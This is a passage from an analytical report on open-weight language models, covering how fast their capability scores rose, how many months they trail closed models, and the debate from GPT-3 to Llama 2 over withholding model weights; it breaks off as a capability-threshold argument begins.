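From Llama 2-70B to Kimi K2.6, the score rose by 38 points in 33 months, or about 1.2 points a month. The rate was 0.9 points a month up to Mixtral 8x22B, then 1.4 up to DeepSeek-V3, 1.8 up to the R1 update, 0.7 up to DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.1 up to Kimi K2.6. The ranges are too wide to draw firm conclusions about these shorter periods, though the fastest one coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI calculates that the best models, open or closed, gained 14 points a year after September 2024, which is also about 1.2 a month.

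### Matching GPT-3's size

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and offered it only as a service. With 175 billion parameters, it was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. It could pick up a task from a few examples in the user's request. Someone who typed three English sentences with their French translations and then a fourth sentence in English would usually get its French translation. GPT-2 could do this only occasionally and badly.

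Several groups tried to build an open equivalent. Connor Leahy, the student who had decided against publishing a copy of GPT-2, helped found the volunteer group EleutherAI, which released GPT-J in 2021. GPT-J was trained on a lot of computer code, among other data, and could complete short programs. Meta followed with OPT-175B, but gave the full-size version only to researchers who applied. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM to write in 46 human languages.

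OPT-175B and BLOOM were as large as GPT-3 but less capable. When researchers at Stanford University tested both on MMLU, OPT-175B scored about 32% and BLOOM about 30%, hardly better than fine-tuned GPT-2. GPT-3 had scored 44%.

### More text for each parameter

OPT-175B and BLOOM were trained on too little text for their size. Epoch AI's compute estimate for BLOOM implies about 350 billion training tokens, or two per parameter, assuming six operations per parameter per token. In March 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on much more text. It outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used slightly more computing. DeepMind concluded that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

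Meta applied this lesson to LLaMA in February 2023. By the same arithmetic, the largest version, LLaMA-65B, was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 22 per parameter. It was little more than a third of the size of OPT-175B and took only about 28% more computing to train, but Meta reported that it scored 63% on MMLU, twice OPT's score. Meta intended LLaMA for approved researchers, but the weights leaked within days.

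Developers then trained models on far more text per parameter than DeepMind had recommended. Training a small model on extra text costs more at first but saves money whenever the model is used. Llama 3-8B, which Meta released in April 2024, has an ECI of 116, compared with 113 for Llama 2-70B, though it is about a ninth of the size and took slightly less computing to train. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the amount of training text for each parameter in use has more than tripled every year since 2022. By 2025 it was about 20 times DeepMind's recommendation.

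Open models before Llama 2 mostly continued whatever text they received, as GPT-2 did, so a user who typed a question might get back more questions. In July 2023, Meta published Llama 2 together with a chat version that it had trained to follow instructions. This kind of fine-tuning uses example requests with good answers, and then people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It adds little knowledge but makes the model's existing knowledge much easier to use. Outsiders could also fine-tune Llama 2. Two days after it came out, the British company Stability AI released Stable Beluga 2, a fine-tuned version with an ECI of 116, three points above the original.

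Meta made its biggest attempt at scaling a year later with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 47 times as much computing to train as Llama 2-70B. Its ECI of 129 equals that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. It could process documents of about 100,000 words, use outside tools such as a search engine, and write usable code. It still took the most computing to train of any open model for which Epoch AI has an estimate.

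### Using part of the model at a time

DeepSeek-V3 overtook Llama 3.1 405B five months later with less than a tenth of the training compute. Much of the saving came from its mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary model uses every parameter to predict every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks, called experts, at each layer, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so processing a token takes about as much computation as it would in an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters.

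Mistral had made this design popular among open developers with its Mixtral models in December 2023 and April 2024, and nearly all the leading open models now use it. Muse Spark Open, for example, has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. Total parameter counts therefore overstate how much models have grown since 2024. DeepSeek-V3 uses far fewer parameters for each token than OPT-175B.

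Using only some of the experts for each token saves computing but not memory, because all of them have to be loaded in case the next token needs them. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 5.6 terabytes, while GPT-2's fit on a phone. Running the largest models through a hosting service isn't always cheap either. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, put the cost of an average task in its tests at $0.94 for Kimi K3, $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

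### Learning to reason by trial and error

Until 2024, developers mostly improved models by giving them more or better text to imitate. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1-preview, a closed model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek published the first comparable open model, R1, in January 2025, along with a description of the method.

The method is reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of providing examples to copy. The developer gives the model a problem with an answer that software can check, such as a mathematics question or a programming exercise with tests. The model writes many attempts, each with its own working. The software marks the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. Over many thousands of problems, R1 came to write long chains of reasoning in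 which it checked its steps and abandoned approaches that failed, without anyone having to write those chains for it.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the extra training added only about 6% to the computing, yet the ECI rose from 133 to 140. A cleaner comparison comes from July 2025, when Alibaba updated Qwen3-235B in two versions. One reasons before answering and has an ECI of 146, while the other answers immediately and has an ECI of 139. Part of that difference comes from the extra computing used to run the reasoning version, which writes far more text for each answer and so costs more to use.

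Other developers soon adopted the technique. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, its first open language model since GPT-2, was a reasoning model small enough to run on a single high-end chip. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025 without long reasoning, had an ECI score of 141, and the reasoning version released in November scored 146. Progress sped up among closed models as well. The top ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links this to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing fits only roughly, since the speedup began some months before the first reasoning model came out.

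### From answering questions to doing the work

R1 could solve hard mathematics problems, but Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They exaggerate, but R1 was certainly a poor agent. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with access to tools. It issues a command, such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times. A model that gives good single answers can still fail at this, because it strays from the goal or fails to detect its own mistakes.

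Developers now train models directly for work as agents. They use the same reinforcement learning as for reasoning, but the model carries out a whole task in a simulated computer, and the reward depends on whether the finished work passes its tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2 models, Z.ai's GLM-5 series (which began in February 2026) and DeepSeek V4 (April) were all trained this way. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, writes that open models became capable of open-ended work as agents with GLM-5.2, in June. Kimi K3 followed in July and GLM-5.3, the strongest open model at hacking, in August. Alibaba also previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

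Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much developers now rely on reinforcement learning. Moonshot took the finished Kimi K3 and, without changing its size, gave it much more of this training across hundreds of kinds of work. The score on Moonshot's private test of long programming tasks rose from 56% to 61%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. In another internal trial, the model had to make a digital human body with 402 muscles walk. It wrote the simulator, ran experiments and revised its controller over 167 rounds of work. The figure collapsed within seconds at first but walked for 11.2 seconds by the end.

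Moonshot chose that example itself, so an independent test gives a better idea of what open models can reliably do. In CAISI's PortBench, a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. CAISI then runs hidden tests to check that the new version behaves like the original. GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the tests and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 44%.

GPT-2 could not have started on this task. It could process only 1,024 tokens at once, including its own output, so most such programs would not have fit. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens, enough for a large program and its documentation. GPT-2 also could not open files or run code, and it did not follow instructions. Given the source code, it would have continued it with something that looked similar.

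### How far to trust the scores

Developers choose which results to publish, and independent tests can produce much weaker ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained for because CAISI has never published it. GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, and by 36 points on PortBench.

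Some of that contrast may come from the tests' difficulty, since strong models score close together near the top of an easy test and spread out on a hard one, even if none was trained on the questions. CAISI is also an American government body judging a Chinese competitor, but it ran the weights on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's reported scores. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model at its release and about as capable as GPT-5.2, which has an ECI of 154.

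Epoch AI likewise sees some evidence that open developers tune their models to public benchmarks more than closed developers do. It runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which limits selective reporting but doesn't stop developers from tuning their models to public tests. The ECI scores of open models may therefore be somewhat too high. This matters more for comparisons with closed models than for the overall trend, because tuning can't plausibly explain the progress from models that continue a paragraph to models that rewrite a program.

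Test scores can also fail to reflect how pleasant or dependable a model is to use. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues selected, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the better software Anthropic provides around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

### How the lead passed to China

Meta dominated open models in 2023, but by 2024 no country had a secure lead. In Epoch AI's scores, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was ahead in June, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B from September, by margins too small to be meaningful. Microsoft's Phi-4 led for two weeks in December. Then DeepSeek-V3 came out, and in the data up to May 2026 no American open model caught up with the best Chinese one again.

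American developers partly withdrew from the competition to build the best open models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, only matched DeepSeek-V3, and R1 already scored seven points higher. Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, a year later as a closed model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the best American open model of 2025, but it came out eleven days after the updated Qwen3 and scored five points lower.

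Chinese companies had their own reasons to release open models. Moonshot ran short of computing power within three days of launching Kimi K3 and had to stop taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that releasing the weights let Moonshot spread the model through other companies' computers. This explanation is plausible, but Moonshot did not comment. The cheaper training methods also helped, since a developer no longer needed Meta's budget to build a leading open model.

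By mid-October 2026, Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open models that were better than any Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, two American models released that week. Beam was the first model from the start-up Reflection. Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2 but below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and estimated that it had roughly halved the American lag behind Chinese open models. Western models also attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and ability, so the best-performing open model is not necessarily the most influential.

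Moonshot moved ahead again in early November, when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Artificial Analysis had already scored the model above several of the newest closed models, and Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that no open model had ranked so high before. On 1 December Amazon released the weights of Ergo, now the strongest American open model. Raschka compares the two on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a separate scale for tracking models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 and Ergo 323, which puts the best American open model about three months behind the best Chinese one.

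## How soon does a restricted capability become freely available?

Open models have improved quickly, but so have closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Raschka estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the most capable models. That is about half the time the Brown University students needed to match GPT-2 in 2019.

Few people own a computer that could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, and fewer could afford to train an equivalent. A capability that is first available only through one company's service therefore spreads slowly. An open model usually matches it within months. A model small enough for a home computer takes longer, and it can be years before an outsider can train something similar on a small budget.

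### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI's estimates use the ECI, its combined score from many benchmarks. In a study covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI repeated the same steps for every day:

1. Find the open model with the highest ECI among those already available.
2. Look back at which model, open or closed, held the highest score on each earlier date.
3. Find the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better than the open model.
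4. Count the days since then.

The average over the whole period was four months.

The result depends heavily on what "significantly better" means. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI refits the index to many random samples of the benchmark results, a technique called bootstrapping. If the open model beats the earlier leader in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up.

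This rule favors open models, since one that loses in 94 samples out of 100 still counts as matching the closed one. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. A rough check supports the longer figure. The best open model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one, and Epoch AI calculates that the frontier advances by 14 points a year. At that rate, the frontier takes almost seven months to advance 8 points.

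The lag depends on which date it is counted from. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which has an ECI of 151.6, on 20 April 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150.0, on 7 August 2025, so GPT-5's level of ability took 256 days to become available for download. But the frontier did not pass Kimi K2.6's score until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which has an ECI of 153.5. Epoch AI counts from that later date, which gives a lag of 153 days.

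Kimi K2.6 also scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) and Gemini 3 Flash (150.9), two closed models released after Gemini 3 Pro. Those results don't shorten the lag, because neither closed model was the best when it was released. The generous rule might shorten it, since Gemini 3 Pro's two-point lead is small compared with the uncertainty in both scores.

### Has the lag become shorter?

Over the long run, open models have taken less time to match closed ones. Two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3, open models of the same size still scored well below it on MMLU. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the open DeepSeek-V2 matched it about 14 months later, according to Epoch AI, which counted a model one point behind as a match. Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, a month after Claude's release. Open models kept that parity until OpenAI released its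 first reasoning models in September 2024.

The averages are harder to compare. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the lag at about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months. Its October 2025 study, which used the ECI, found an average of three months for the period since January 2023. Part of that fall comes from the change of method, so it doesn't mean that open developers became four times as fast. The increase to four months in 2026 is not a clear trend either, because the unrounded figure in the 2025 study was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3.

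Cloutier and colleagues find a steadier pattern in how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each era: the time halves from one era to the next. Open models took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, the first dependable agent. But three cases are very few, and the last figure depends on which model is chosen. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open models needed six months to pass it. If GPT-5.2 is used instead, the time fell by less than a third from the previous era.

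In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, showed how misleading such trends can be. The lag on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking since mid-2024, and Dborin extended the trend line, which reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka's estimate of the lag was 93 days.

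### Why estimates range from two months to ten

The estimated lag depends most on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months.

CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's but gives every task the same slope, so a given difference in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. A 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest closed model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

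The size of that gap depended on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, within three points of GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On PortBench, CAISI's program-rewriting test, the scores were 44% and 78%. Neither developer could look up the questions in the last two tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek's model look worst.

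The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) matches each leading open model with the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on Artificial Analysis's index. The table shows its results for two open models alongside the other estimates.

| Open model | Tests | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
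| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis's index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's selection | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Z.ai's coding results | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis's index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cloutier and colleagues' agent tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's selection | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

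Open models look best in their developers' own figures. A wider comparison of 17 benchmarks shows a similar split, with open models trailing by about 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The most likely explanation is that open developers tune their models more heavily to public tests, though some may also have failed to remove the test questions from their training data. Private testing can also be unfair to open models if the tester uses a hosting company that runs them badly, but this does not explain CAISI's results because it ran the models on its own servers.

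The estimated lag also depends on the starting date. CAISI counted about eight months from GPT-5's release, while Epoch AI would count from the day a better model replaced GPT-5 at the frontier, which puts a model equal to GPT-5 in late April 2026 about five months behind. CAISI also compares American models with Chinese ones, which is not quite the same as comparing closed models with open ones. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, partly because the best open models were American for much of that time.

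An average can also hide large differences between skills. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. In building web pages, an open developer briefly had no lag. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that when Kimi K3 launched in July, it beat Claude Fable 5, then about a month old, in tests by the evaluator Arena. The headline was exaggerated, because Mozilla still put the best open model five ECI points behind the best closed one on 1 September.

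Mozilla also expressed the lag as a difference in the length of tasks that models can handle. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures task length by how long a skilled person would take, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the best closed model manages twelve-hour tasks, the best open one manages tasks of about seven hours.

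For general ability, the evidence from 2026 suggests a lag of about four to eight months, with independent tests that use private questions pointing to the upper half of that range. Raschka's figure of 93 days is lower, but it comes from a single index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is too new for most of the other measurements.

### Closed models that nobody outside can use

These estimates count from a closed model's release, but its developer had the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days, or about seven months, before its release. DeepSeek-V2 caught up 14 months after that release, so anyone could download the capability about 21 months after OpenAI had it. For a more recent case, Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5 to the public.

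Companies also keep some models from general release for safety, for commercial reasons or to stay ahead of rivals. Epoch AI can't give a model an ECI without enough public benchmark results, so its estimates leave out many of these models. CAISI tested one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. The model passed 80% of PortBench's hidden tests, compared with 61% for the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8 and 42% for GLM-5.2.

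The true gap between the laboratories is therefore larger than the published lag, but by less than the full length of these delays, because open developers also hold their models for a while before publishing them. Someone waiting to download the capability still has to wait through the entire delay.

### How open developers catch up

A developer that knows a method works can avoid many of the experiments that led to it. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained o1, but several other companies had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the older example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

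Open developers also learn from each other, as they did from DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that this exchange helps Chinese companies stay near the frontier despite having much less computing power than American ones. People who change employers also take knowledge with them. But closed developers can read the same papers and hire the same people. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, so talent does not move mainly to open developers.

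Training on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, more clearly helps developers who are behind. They send the stronger model many questions, collect its answers and reasoning, and fine-tune their own model to produce similar text. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the trial and error that made those answers good.

DeepSeek demonstrated the effect by distilling R1 into smaller Qwen models. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 97% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 93% and 49%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84% and 34%. The small models kept much more of R1's mathematical technique than of its scientific knowledge, so a distilled model can score close to its teacher on one test and far below it on another.

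Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability several times over. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens of text, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude, and The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, made the same accusation against Moonshot. Even if the accusations are correct, they don't establish how much of the companies' progress came from distillation. Training a model to work as an agent usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which each developer has to do for itself.

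Competitors can distill a stronger model only if they can use it. A company that sells access to a model but withholds its weights still gives competitors a way to obtain training data, although it can try to detect and block them. If only the company's own staff can use the model, competitors may still learn that the capability exists and work out how to achieve it, but they have to produce the training data themselves.

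### What slows them down

Computing power is the main constraint. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Some of the money pays for larger models, but most goes on experiments, including tests of whether a promising idea still works at full scale. Copying can't remove the whole delay. If a training run takes three months, a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still be at least three months late.

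The difference in spending may be growing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. The leading closed developers can also use their own best models to speed up their research.

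In April 2026, *Keeping up with the GPTs* concluded that developers with a tenth of the computing power probably could not fully catch up, and that the lag was unlikely to shrink much in the next two or three years. The head of Z.ai has suggested that the gap between Chinese and American models may be widening. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro have since come closer to the frontier than that would suggest. They have not overtaken it, so the conclusion about computing power still stands, but open developers with a tenfold disadvantage have so far lagged by months rather than years.

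The lag also depends on a few companies' willingness to publish their models. By April 2026, Alibaba had shown signs of keeping more of its models closed, while Baidu had abandoned its closed approach after DeepSeek's success with R1. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all stopped releasing weights, the lag could lengthen sharply even if their researchers' knowledge stayed the same.

### When does the capability fit on a home computer?

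In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0, for example, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

A graphics card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, or 29.8 in binary units. The software uses about 2 of these, and the model's record of the text it is processing uses 6.6, assuming about 8,000 tokens. That leaves 21.2 for the model's parameters. Developers normally store each parameter in 16 bits, but quantisation rounds it to about 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. Each parameter then takes up 0.54 bytes on average, so the card can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters.

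The lag was a little over seven months on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It was about six months on Artificial Analysis's index, and more than twelve months when people compared answers and voted for the one they preferred. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag may be longer in real use than on the tests.

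Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, fits the same range. It is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on an RTX 5090. According to Epoch AI, it has an ECI of 144.9. The frontier passed that level in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, so the small model was about ten months behind.

A model working as an agent is harder to fit on one card because it has to keep track of much more text. Epoch AI estimates that 20,000 tokens would take up about 15 gigabytes instead of 6.6. That would leave 12.8 gigabytes for the weights, enough for roughly 25 billion parameters. A long programming task can involve several hundred thousand tokens. There are ways to compress the model's record of these tokens, but a small model that answers exam questions as well as last year's frontier models may still be unable to do the jobs they can do.

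The largest open models are far too large for a home computer. Even at 0.54 bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up about 1.5 terabytes. Storing them would require 48 RTX 5090s, which would cost up to $120,000 at the 2025 price, and processing any text would require additional memory.

Renting is more practical. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* offers a rough guess that a model with 8 trillion parameters would need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. Scaled down to Kimi K3's size, that implies about 35 chips and $3,500 a day. The article argues that such costs would keep a very capable open model out of most people's hands. They would stop a teenager with a gaming computer, but would be a much weaker obstacle for an organised criminal group and hardly any for a government. People who don't mind a hosting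 company seeing their requests can avoid the fixed cost and pay for each task.

Smaller models that run on home computers may come to match today's largest models. A speaker at a conference run by AI Engineer said that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, running on a gaming graphics card, was already better than Llama 3 405B. In another presentation from AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called that estimate conservative. GLM-5.2 roughly equals GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, so the prediction implies a lag of about two years before an equivalent runs at home. That is at least twice the lag Epoch AI measured in 2025, but it is one developer's forecast and concerns more demanding work.

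### When can an outsider afford to train an equivalent?

GPT-2 is the best case for measuring this, because people have been reproducing it since 2019. Gokaslan and Cohen's copy used about $50,000 of cloud computing. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained a full-size version with llm.c, a compact program for training language models. The training took 24 hours on eight H100 chips and cost $672. By the end of January 2026, Karpathy's newer project, nanochat, could train a model to match GPT-2's average score on 22 tests in about three hours, for $73.

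The yearly rate of decline is the ratio of the two costs raised to the power 1/t, where t is the number of years between them.

| Date | Reproduction | Cost | Average yearly fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen | about $50,000 | – |
| July 2024 | Karpathy, llm.c | $672 | 2.4 times cheaper each year |
| January 2026 | Karpathy, nanochat | $73 | 4.2 times cheaper each year |

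Over the whole period, the cost fell by a factor of about 685, or about 2.8 each year. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the first two projects copied GPT-2's size and the third only had to match its test scores. Faster chips explain part of the fall before 2024 but almost none of it afterwards, because Karpathy used eight H100s both times, which rented for $28 an hour in 2024 and $24 in 2026. Nearly all the later saving came from better software, training text and model design, which cut the training time from 24 hours to three.

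Newer models cost much more to train. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million in computing, excluding earlier experiments and salaries. If that cost fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, it would take about four and a half years, until the middle of 2029, to reach the $50,000 that the Brown students needed. The rate might differ for a model like V3, because GPT-2 is tiny by comparison and hobbyists have put unusual effort into making it cheaper to train.

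Outsiders who want V3's abilities rarely need to wait that long, because they can download V3 or fine-tune a smaller, newer model that performs as well. The cost of training from scratch would matter most if every developer that could afford a large model stopped publishing weights. Outsiders would then have only the models already released, and would have to pay to train anything more capable themselves.

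## How did the case for restriction change from 2020 to 2024?

OpenAI took nine months to publish all of GPT-2, but it kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private. From June 2020, approved customers could use GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model on OpenAI's computers. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology.

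### Was GPT-3 closed for safety or for profit?

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering a service instead of a download, listing revenue first and misuse last. Sales would help pay for its research. GPT-3 was so large that few organisations could have run it themselves. Finally, OpenAI could respond to misuse of a service, whereas it could not change people's access to a published model.

OpenAI did act on its safety reason for restricting GPT-3. Customers needed its approval before launching a product, and reviewers asked who would use it, how it might go wrong and how freely users could generate text. OpenAI also promised to cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing. Similar controls later helped against state-backed hackers. OpenAI (2024) reports that it worked with Microsoft to disrupt groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and points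 out that it would never have noticed hackers who had their own copies. It does not say how much losing access hindered the hackers.

In September 2020 OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products (OpenAI, 2020). The deal is consistent with both fear of misuse and commercial interest, since a large company under contract is unlikely to send spam. By 2023 people could download Meta's more capable LLaMA, so publishing GPT-3 would have given criminals little they could not already get. Yet when OpenAI listed models it had opened in 2024, it named CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech, but not GPT-3. Fear of misuse may explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-3 in 2020, but commercial interest better explains why it continued to do so.

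The two motives also overlapped. In *Language model safety and misuse*, written after about two years of running the service, OpenAI reports that basic safety research made its models more useful commercially, and that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

### How LLaMA became public

In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of LLaMA but offered no commercial licence. According to Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, the company had reason to be cautious. Three months earlier, it had let anyone try Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, and the model invented research papers and described the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta shut the demonstration down after three days of criticism.

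Within days of LLaMA's release, somebody put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the copies kept spreading. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, warned people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attacks".

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. The misuse they could document was mild, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, but they thought it easy to imagine spammers and cybercriminals adopting LLaMA.

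The senators accepted that openness helps outsiders find faults and stops a few companies from dominating the field. Their main objection was that Meta appeared not to have assessed the consequences of the LLaMA leak, which they considered predictable. They also asked whether Meta had any rule for withholding a model from the public once it reached a certain size or could perform certain tasks. Zuckerberg declined to comment, but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source AI*.

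Inside Meta, the leak strengthened the case for openness. Researchers and companies wrote to its leaders asking for a model they could legally build on. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who ran the research laboratory, wanted to publish the next version. Other executives asked how Meta would charge for a model it had given away, and what the legal consequences would be if someone used it for hacking. Zuckerberg sided with LeCun and Pineau. On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta published Llama 2 for research and commercial use, with restrictions on companies that had more than 700 million monthly users.

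A year later Meta released the much stronger Llama 3.1 405B. Zuckerberg explained that Meta did not depend on selling access to its models, so giving them away cost it little revenue, and that a popular open model would protect it from depending on a competitor's closed one. OpenAI earned money by keeping its best models closed and Meta expected to gain by opening its own, so neither company's choice is good evidence of how dangerous the models were.

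Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, did not object to open models in general but thought it was wrong to keep releasing increasingly powerful ones. By then, this had become the main argument for restriction.

### The argument for a capability threshold

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, set out the argument in detail. It can be reduced to five premises and a conclusion:

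1. Models are becoming more capable, and some may soon help people cause mass deaths or disrupt essential services.
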